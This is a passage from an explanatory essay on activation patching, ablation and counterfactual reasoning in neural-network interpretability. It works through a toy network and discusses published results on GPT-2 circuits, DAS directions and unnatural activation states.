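A more important limitation is that backtracking can't reveal causal structure. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models have the same solution for every setting of the background variables, they agree on every backtracking counterfactual, whichever backtracking conditional we choose. To see what this means for a network, change one equation of the toy network from h2 = x1 + x2 to h2 = h1 + x2. Since h1 always equals x1, all activations and outputs stay the same on all four inputs. But setting h1 to 0 on input 10 now changes h2 as well:

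| | h2 = x1 + x2 | h2 = h1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 10, unedited | y = 2 | y = 2 |
| Input changed to 00 | y = 0 | y = 0 |
| Input 10 with h1 set to 0 | y = 1 | y = 0 |

Someone who recorded every activation on every input couldn't tell these two networks apart, but could do so by making an edit or reading the equations. This is the main reason to edit networks, since comparing prompts is simpler and never puts the network in an artificial state.

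### Different questions

The philosopher James Woodward sees no need to choose between backtracking and interventional counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote his view that they are "just different, with different truth conditions". Backtracking counterfactuals suit diagnosis, where we want to know how the past would have had to be different for the present to be different. We need interventional counterfactuals when we want to know whether one thing causes another.

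Psychological experiments suggest that people switch between the two in roughly this way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work by Gerstenberg and others in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event. Most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

Counterfactual explanations in machine learning are a version of backtracking. They identify the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's decision. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the full method to images, including handwritten digits. In the digit dataset, bright strokes tend to be thick. When the method is used to find what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, it returns one that is also thicker, because it leaves the process that generates the images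 unchanged.

For a language model, the corresponding question might be what in a prompt made the model refuse. A good answer is a similar prompt that the model doesn't refuse. But changing the prompt is a poor way to test whether a particular attention head contributes to refusals, because it may also change the activations of nearly every other component.

### What each experiment changes

The table below shows how the common interpretability experiments fit into this scheme. The last column shows each experiment's effect on the toy network, starting from input 10.

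| Experiment | Input to the final run | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two prompts | Changed to 00 | Unchanged | h1 = 0, h2 = 0, y = 0 |
| Zero ablation of h1 | Still 10 | h1 = 0 | h1 = 0, h2 = 1, y = 1 |
| Patching h1 from source input 00 | Still 10 | h1 = the recorded value, 0 | h1 = 0, h2 = 1, y = 1 |
| Steering h1 by −1 | Still 10 | h1 = x1 − 1 | h1 = 0, h2 = 1, y = 1 |

Activation patching combines the two kinds of change. The source run differs from the base run only in its input, and the edited run has the base input but a changed mechanism. The result is an interventional counterfactual, because the source run contributes only the value to insert. Source input 01 would have given the same result as 00, since h1 is 0 on both. The outcome therefore doesn't show what the network would have done on the source prompt.

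Patching becomes more like changing the input as the patch gets larger. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, patching a whole layer has the same effect on the output as changing the prompt. Patching one attention head is far from equivalent to that.

The classification also depends on what we count as part of the system. When Chatzi and colleagues replaced "blue" with "purple" in a generated text, they gave the network a different input for the next forward pass. But in a model of the whole generation process, the network and sampler produced the word "blue", so replacing it overrides a mechanism.

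Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that any hard intervention can be redescribed as a change of input. They give a variable an additional background term, R, which is either a marker for "normal operation" or a value. For h1, the new equation is

h1 = x1 if R is set to normal operation, and h1 = R otherwise.

Setting h1 to 0 on input 10 now means running a larger program, whose equations never change, on the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, R = 0. Patching software works much the same way. The researcher supplies a prompt and a list of activations to overwrite, and if the list is empty, the network runs normally.

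### What an edited run is evidence of

The redescription answers the worry that it makes no sense to ask about an activation that could not have been different. The edited network is itself a deterministic program, so it has exactly one output for each input, and anyone with the weights can compute that output. It breaks none of its own equations, just as Lewis's miracles break no law of the world they happen in. "If h1 had been 0 on input 10, the output would have been 1" is therefore as definite a claim as "the output on input 10 is 2", if we read it as a claim about this edit.

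An intervention can have a definite result that is irrelevant to the original network. If we replaced the equation for y with y = 7, the output would be 7, and we would learn nothing about the original network. We can learn about the original from an edited run only because the edit leaves some of its functions in place.

When we set h1 to 0 on input 10, we leave the function for y unchanged. It receives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 and returns 1. The same function in the unedited network would also return 1 for these arguments, so we can use the edited run to learn about that part of the unedited network. On input 10, the unedited network applies the function to h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 and gets 2.

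In this case, we can check the result without an edit, because input 01 also gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, and its output is also 1. A blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, describes a theory that tests equations in general in a similar way. In its example, you win if you bet and the coin lands heads. For each combination of bet and coin, we check whether the equation gives the right result in the most similar worlds where that combination occurs. An equation can pass this test even if no single world combines the actual past with a different bet. For networks, the test works without edits only if some input produces the combination we are interested in.

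Two further claims go beyond a function's values. One is that h1 = 1 was a cause of the output on input 10. This follows if we accept Woodward's theory that causing something means making a difference to it under an intervention. The other is that h1 is how the network represents the input's first digit. No single edit establishes that, because h2 also contains the first digit.

### Woodward's conditions

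Woodward's theory doesn't accept every manipulation as an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulation that is supposed to show whether X causes Y has to meet four conditions:

1. The manipulation alone determines the value of X.
2. It doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug fails this condition if the act of treatment has a placebo effect.
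3. Nothing that causes the manipulation also affects Y by another route. Suppose an experimenter reads the air pressure and sets the dial of a barometer to match. The dial will still predict storms, although it causes none of them.
4. All other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path from the manipulation through X to Y.

Setting h1 to 0 in the toy network meets all four conditions. The constant fully determines h1, nothing else in the program reads the edit, and h2 is still 1. Steering fails the first condition because the original value of h1 still contributes to the new one. Steering experiments can still be informative, but they measure the effect of adding to the original value.

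A careless comparison can violate the third condition. Suppose researchers steer a model only on prompts it was likely to refuse, and compare the results with unsteered runs on other prompts. The content of the prompts then affects both whether they steer and what the model outputs. Running every prompt both with and without steering removes the problem.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an intervention has to be possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might well disturb the tides in other ways. Woodward still accepts the causal claim, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. Researchers do carry out network edits, so counting them as interventions doesn't depend on allowing impossible ones. The network couldn't have made the change by itself, but Woodward's conditions don't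 require that.

### The charge of circularity

All four conditions mention causes or effects, so it would be circular to define "X causes Y" as "an intervention on X would change Y". The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid this in 1993 by starting from our experience of acting freely. In their view, X causes Y if bringing about X would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about Y. As the encyclopedia points out, free action isn't enough, because the experimenter with the barometer acts freely too, and we need causal conditions again to exclude such cases.

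Glynn, in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, thinks the circularity is a good reason to go back to Lewis. He argues that causal models work just as well if small miracles bring about the changes, and in Lewis's theory these miracles don't require a prior notion of cause.

Woodward argues that his definition is circular but not viciously so. To test whether X causes Y, we need to know some causal facts about the manipulation and the other variables, but not whether X causes Y. Otherwise nobody could learn anything from an experiment. The definition isn't empty either, because it classifies some cases differently from rival theories. If a plant dies for lack of water, the gardener's failure to water it is a cause by Woodward's standard, but not according to theories that require a transfer of energy from cause to effect. Networks have similar cases. On input 01, h1 is 0 and the output is 1. Setting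 h1 to 1 would raise the output to 2, so by Woodward's standard h1 being 0 is one of the causes of the output.

This defence is convincing for activations that a researcher can identify by their place in the network. The researcher has to know that the edit changes h1 and leaves the other functions unchanged, and can learn this from the code before knowing anything about the edit's effect on the output. This won't satisfy someone who wants causation defined in non-causal terms, but the experiment doesn't need such a definition.

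The circularity is more troublesome when the supposed cause is a concept. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model answers "Paris" because it represents the building's city. The activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt might also carry the information that the building is in France. If that information is enough to produce "Paris", the patch affects the output without going through the representation of the city, which violates the second condition. To rule this out, the researcher would have to know what else the activation carries and how that affects the answer, which is often what the experiment was supposed to find out.

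## Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation, patching from input 00 and steering by −1 all gave the same output when we edited h1 on input 10, because each of them set h1 to 0. Usually the methods insert different values. Suppose we want to know what the network would have returned on input 10, where the output is 2, if h2 had not contributed:

| Replacement for h2 | Value inserted | y on input 10 |
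|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean over the four inputs | 1 | 2 |
| Value from input 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Value from a random input | 0, 1, 1 or 2 | 3.25 on average |

The function for y requires a value for h2, so "not contributing" has no definite meaning until we choose one. Setting h2 to zero triples the output because it makes the ReLU term nonzero, and that term is zero in every unedited run. Replacing h2 with its mean changes nothing, but only because h2 already equals its mean on this input. On input 00 or 11, the same replacement would change the output by 1.

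### What each method measures

Zero ablation shows what happens when later layers lose everything a component supplies, including whatever it supplies on every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. A ReLU neuron does output zero whenever it is inactive, but an attention head normally adds something on every input, and training has adjusted the later layers to that contribution.

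Mean ablation and resample ablation remove less than zero ablation does. Both preserve what a component's activations share across a chosen dataset, so they test whether the variation from prompt to prompt matters. Unlike the mean, a resampled value also supplies specific wrong information, and researchers have to average the results over many draws.

The difference between zero and mean ablation matters for indirect object identification (IOI), the task behind the most studied circuit in a language model. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. In IOI, the model has to continue a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Every prompt in their dataset calls for a name, so mean ablation preserves the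 information that a name comes next, whereas zero ablation can destroy it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model picks the right one.

Patching from a paired prompt is even more selective, because it shows only which components handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give several source inputs for the base input "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Patching does not reveal components that handle what the prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes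 a coding task in which both prompts of each pair contained the same variable name. Patching missed the part of the circuit that copied this name to the end of the prompt, which is one reason the researchers chose mean ablation.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses noise instead of a paired prompt. The researcher records a run on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then adds random noise to the encodings of the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. They restore the recorded value of one component at a time and measure how much of the lost probability returns. This shows which activations carry enough information about the landmark to restore the answer.

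Path patching shows whether one component affects another directly. An early head might affect the output only through a later head, or it might affect the output directly while the later head amplifies or cancels its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases but that path patching can tell them apart.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether a component uses only the information that a hypothesis assigns to it. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input that shares this information. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. Suppose we think that h2 only passes on the second digit. Inputs 10 and 00 have the same second digit, so we can replace h2 on input 10 with its value from 00. The output changes from 2 to 6, so the hypothesis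 is wrong. If we think instead that h2 counts the ones, we can insert its value from 01, and the output stays at 2. The full method makes such replacements separately along every path from input to output. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes this impractical.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. "Deletion" removes information about the prompt that later layers need. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that later layers respond as if to a different prompt, or to an input unlike any in training. To measure only deletion, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the original ones, averaged over the task. They find this constant by gradient descent,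 usually starting from the mean activation.

No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement amounts to drawing one constant after another. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes all of the additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss with the best constant was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By their account, spoofing therefore caused most of the loss measured with the earlier methods.

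A replacement value can achieve a low loss through a mechanism that the unedited network doesn't use, as the toy network shows. We measure loss as the squared error averaged over the four inputs. Replacing h2 with zero gives a loss of 6.5, resampling gives 2.25, and the mean gives 0.5. The best constant, about 0.85, gives a loss of 0.32 and an output of about 2.59 on input 10. But h2 never has this value in an unedited run, and the constant beats the mean only because it switches on the ReLU term slightly whenever the first digit is 1.

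### Patching in both directions

Researchers usually call a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and an altered version "corrupted". In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts activations from the clean prompt to see which restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted prompt to see which break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary.

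They illustrate the difference between denoising and noising with logic gates. If the model needs the correct signal from both A and B (an AND gate), denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value. Noising either one breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), denoising either component restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect.

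"Sufficient" here means sufficient together with everything the two prompts share. A late component can also pass the test because its clean value already includes the effects of earlier components. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a neuron completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer, although in a normal run the neuron depends on an earlier attention head for the word "Nobel".

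When researchers test a whole circuit, they can patch either the circuit or everything outside it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* names the four resulting tests. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, they should come out as follows:

| | Patch the circuit | Patch everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clean values into a corrupted run | Behaviour returns (sufficiency) | Behaviour stays absent (completeness) |
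| Corrupted values into a clean run | Behaviour disappears (necessity) | Behaviour remains (independence) |

In the post's toy experiment, several sets of components had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, so the highest-scoring set stood out only when everything else was patched.

Denoising and noising can even disagree about the sign of an effect. Take 10 as the clean input of our toy network and 00 as the corrupted one, with outputs of 2 and 0. Inserting the clean h2 = 1 into the run on 00 raises the output from 0 to 1, so h2 seems to contribute 1. Inserting the corrupted h2 = 0 into the run on 10 raises the output from 2 to 6, so h2 seems to contribute −4. The difference between the two estimates is called the interaction:

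interaction = y(clean) − y(corrupted, with clean h2) − y(clean, with corrupted h2) + y(corrupted) = 2 − 1 − 6 + 0 = −5

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus this interaction. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. If the later computation is smooth, the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's activation moves between the two prompts, how far the activations that bypass it move, and how sharply the later computation curves. The interaction is zero when the later computation is linear, so the toy network would give the same estimate in both directions without its ReLU term.

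The interaction should therefore grow as the prompts become less alike, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it does. When they moved the activations of six IOI heads step by step from the clean to the corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each method. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

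Denoising and noising each miss effects that the other reveals. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, ranked first in denoising, with an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, but twelfth in noising, with an effect of only 0.294. The nine heads that detect and track the repeated name had almost no effect in denoising, because a prompt with three different names has no repeated name to detect. In noising, all nine ranked in the top 26. The two rankings measure a head's effect against different backgrounds, so neither is the correct one.

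### How the output is scored

Researchers also have to choose a number to represent the output. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, if a patch adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, the probability of that answer may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference between the right and the wrong answer rises by 2 in either case, but it doesn't reflect the effect of components that promote both answers equally, such as a head that makes all names more likely. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so using it can attribute the whole effect to the one component that causes that change.

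Measuring effects by the probability of the right answer can hide components that work against it. The IOI circuit has two such heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) denoised corrupted prompts on which the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. A harmful head could lower this average by at most 0.03, so one of the two, with an effect of −0.022, didn't stand out from the other heads. Both heads stood out when effects were measured by logit difference.

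The logit difference can also mislead. If it is −5 on the base input and 5 on the source input, a patch that breaks the model and makes every logit equal brings the difference to 0. That counts as 50% recovery, even though the model can no longer answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits as well.

Ratios cause further trouble. To test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it can perform the task alone, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much performance remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula:

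faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores barely better than one with everything ablated, the denominator of the faithfulness score is close to zero. This happened with one set of prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Drawing a different sample of test prompts could shift the same circuit's score by about 122 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for a typical set.

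### How much the findings change

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with paired prompts, which replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of factual questions. Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. They reproduced the peak around layer 16 with noise, but it nearly vanished with paired prompts. The highest peak was two to five times larger with noise than with paired prompts.

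Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information, and found some support for this on IOI. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. When the names were swapped, these heads worked as before, with the roles of the names reversed. With noise added instead, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the names, giving 26% to one and 21% to the other.

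Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit the same and changed only the test. In the original test, the circuit alone retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. Using resampled values instead of means lowered this score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

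What counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method even when the true algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic methods failed to recover the true circuit, but it had defined that circuit by zero ablation, while the methods relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

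Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used paired prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to zero, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them, which might suggest they are specialised. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation.

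Some findings depend much less on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that infers from examples that it should add one to every sum. Ablating a small group of heads returned the model to ordinary addition in every case, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values from a matching prompt. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking of IOI heads based on ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that also accounts for how a head's effect changes once other heads are ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four kinds of value. So part of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement value may come from testing components one at a time.

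### Causes as contrasts

Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, hold that causal claims are contrastive, so a complete claim has the form "this rather than that". Suppose a patient takes half the usual dose of a drug and recovers slowly. Taking half a dose rather than none sped up the recovery, but taking half a dose rather than a full one slowed it. We can't say whether the half dose helped until we specify the alternative.

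This view fits ablation results well. On input 10, h2 being 1 rather than 0 lowered the output by 4, and h2 being 1 rather than 2 lowered it by 1. Both claims are true. Replacing h2 with its mean gives no contrast on this input, because the mean is also 1, and resampling averages over several contrasts. Two papers that report different effects for the same head may therefore both be right.

In everyday life we can often leave the alternative unsaid. If someone says that watering a plant kept it alive, they obviously mean compared with not watering it. The alternative is sometimes just as obvious in a network. For subject-verb agreement it is the other grammatical number, and for a ReLU neuron it may be zero. But an attention head has no "off" state, and a fact about the Eiffel Tower has no single alternative.

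No single replacement value suits every question, so it is more useful to state the contrast being tested and, where the conclusion is meant to be general, to try several. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, tests the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that there is one circuit independent of the method. Li and Janson regard optimal ablation as the canonical choice. It addresses a clear question, how well the rest of the network could do without any information from this component. But the best constant depends on the dataset and the loss function, and asking how the model distinguishes Paris from Rome calls for a different contrast.

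Choosing values that resemble natural activations doesn't guarantee that an edited run uses the network's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but some edits switched them on. Among the edits that produced the expected answer on a pronoun task, those that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

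## States that no input can produce

Setting h2 to zero on input 10 raised the toy network's output from 2 to 6, although h2 normally adds to it. Anyone who had seen only the four unedited runs would expect the output to fall to 1.

The activation h2 is 0 on input 00, but no input produces h2 = 0 together with h1 = 1. The table gives the output for every combination of the values that h1 and h2 take in unedited runs.

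| | h2 = 0 | h2 = 1 | h2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 0 | 0 (input 00) | 1 (input 01) | 2 (no input) |
| h1 = 1 | 6 (no input) | 2 (input 10) | 3 (input 11) |

In unedited runs, h2 is never smaller than h1, so the ReLU term is zero. If an edit sets h2 to 0 while h1 is 1, the term adds 5. Taking the replacement value from a real run doesn't prevent this, because h2 is also 0 on input 00.

No input produces h1 = 0 with h2 = 2 either, but that state causes less trouble. We reached it when we patched h1 into the run on 11 to measure an indirect effect. The ReLU term stays at zero there, so the output is h1 + h2 = 2.

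Whether a state is reachable also depends on which variables we include. If we include the input, every edit that changes an activation produces an unreachable state. For example, no unedited run combines input 10 with h1 = 0. But the function for y reads only h1 and h2, and input 01 produces the same pair of values as the edited run. The condition that matters is that some unedited run could give the later computation the same combination of values. This condition is hard to meet in a transformer, because later components read a residual stream that all earlier components have contributed to.

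### How far edits stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. The toy network fails this condition because only four of the six pairs occur. A layer whose natural activations fill a disc fails it too. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost one gives a point about 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc.

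They also measured the divergence that three kinds of edit cause in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with a combination of a few learned features that approximates it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one or more directions in a layer so that patching along them changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

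Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to compare edited activations with natural ones. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. They used 1,000 activations for DAS, 2,000 for the autoencoder, and 100 contexts at four token positions in each layer for mean-difference patching. For all three methods, the distance was larger than a baseline that compares natural activations with each other. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because distance alone doesn't show whether an edit uses a mechanism foreign to the network's normal operation.

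### Harmless and harmful divergence

In their analysis, divergence from naturally occurring states is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 makes no difference to that layer, even if the new pair never occurs naturally. Similarly, if an activation matters only through its sign, a patch that changes its size but not its sign can create a new combination of activations without changing the behaviour. Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A change that later layers cancel can leave a claim about the output intact but invalidate a claim about the components in between.

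Divergence can be harmful if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs. In one example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network assigns an input to class A if their outputs sum to more than zero. The natural activation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, so it outputs zero for all four vectors.

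Mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to turn B into A. This changes the first class-B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then returns 0.5 and the others return zero, so the network outputs "A" only because of a unit that no natural input activates. A researcher who checked only the output would count the experiment as a success.

Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if we move the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused it. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), on which all three units return zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A either. The projection is a poor test because an average of natural states may be a state that no input produces.

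Harm can also stay hidden at first. In an extension of the example, the edited network answers "A" as expected until a signal from the context grows slightly stronger, then switches to a third class. A signal of that strength wouldn't normally cause this switch.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already reported such a pathway in a real language model. They explain the idea with a small network of their own:

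a = x, b = 0, c = x
y = 2b + c

The output equals the input, and only c passes the input on to the output. The component a is called "causally disconnected" because changing it never affects the output, and b is called "dormant" because it is constant on natural inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching c gives an output of 5, as expected, but patching the combined direction a + b also gives 5. The sum a + b is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the patch adds 2 to both a and b. Now a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, so y = 4 + 1 = 5. The patch gets its information about the source input from a and changes the output through b, although neither passes the input to the output in an unedited run.

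They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to train one direction for this in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's logit preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

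| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means not read by the main name-copying heads. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching a single direction in it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a new pathway rather than revealing an existing one.

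MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the weights that follow turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the layer has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how networks spread information across neurons. Natural activations vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

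To show this, they apply the test in the last row of the table to c, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains.

This figure depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues use the shortened vector, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. They expect rescaling to make the loss even larger, but it restores the full output of 5. It also restores the full effect for a + b, because all directions that affect the output in this network point the same way once their disconnected parts are removed. With the shortened vectors, a + b keeps 40% of its effect, more than c does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in the small network,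 though not quite for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the next step reads up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so removing half of the preference is a large effect for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, this shows only that some direction can produce the desired answer. That objection doesn't apply to the IOI task, where the tests used new names and new sentence templates.

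The two groups agree on more than readers might expect from the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues reproduced the finding that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position of the names and the MLP hardly does. They are also right that using a disconnected part isn't in itself an error. Even patching c alone leads to a state that no input can produce, with a = 1 and c = 5, but the output doesn't depend on a, so the mechanism is the usual one. Patching a + b works only because b takes a value that it never has naturally. It can show how someone could control the output, but not how the network normally computes it.

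Makelov and colleagues concede that their description of the small network depends on treating a, b and c as its parts, since in other coordinates a + b could play the role of c. They argue that in a real model, such a change of coordinates would have to mix components that do different jobs. They also can't rule out that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

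### Parts that exceed the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) helps explain the cancellation. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

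In the small network, the effects add up exactly because the network is linear. With base input 1 and source input 5, patching a + b raises the output by 4, patching a − b lowers it by 4, and patching c raises it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for patching the whole activation. Patching a − b lowers the output only because it moves b in the opposite direction, not because of a second mechanism. By the same rule, patching the rest of GPT-2's MLP activation would have an opposing effect of about 55 percentage points, compared with 17 for the residual stream. The approximation may be rough for changes this large.

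Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts it. On a movie-review task, the learned direction moved one small Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Fourteen models showed this pattern at the last activation before the output.

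This makes a patch's strong effect weaker evidence that researchers have located the concept correctly, whichever side of the dispute one takes. A simple check is to compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The comparison is imperfect because patching whole activations at only some positions can also create unnatural mixtures. In Pythia-410m, for example, patching the positions of the adjective and the verb in a review had about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input.

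### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways themselves, because nobody knows which successful edits to an ordinary network rely on one. Each planted unit responds to activity along some direction in a later layer, but only when that activity exceeds a threshold slightly above the highest level any test prompt produces. They then ran every edit with the planted units on and off. An edit that gave the expected answer only with the units on had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. The benchmark covers 928 set-ups and about 1.4 million edits.

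The simplest detectors measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Grant and colleagues proposed another, which adds the unnatural part of an edited activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

Liu and Chen's detector reruns the edited network while keeping each later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In our toy network with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, this would force the ReLU term back to zero and lower the output from 6 to 1. Checking only the ranges of h1 and h2 would not detect anything unusual, because each value is normal on its own.

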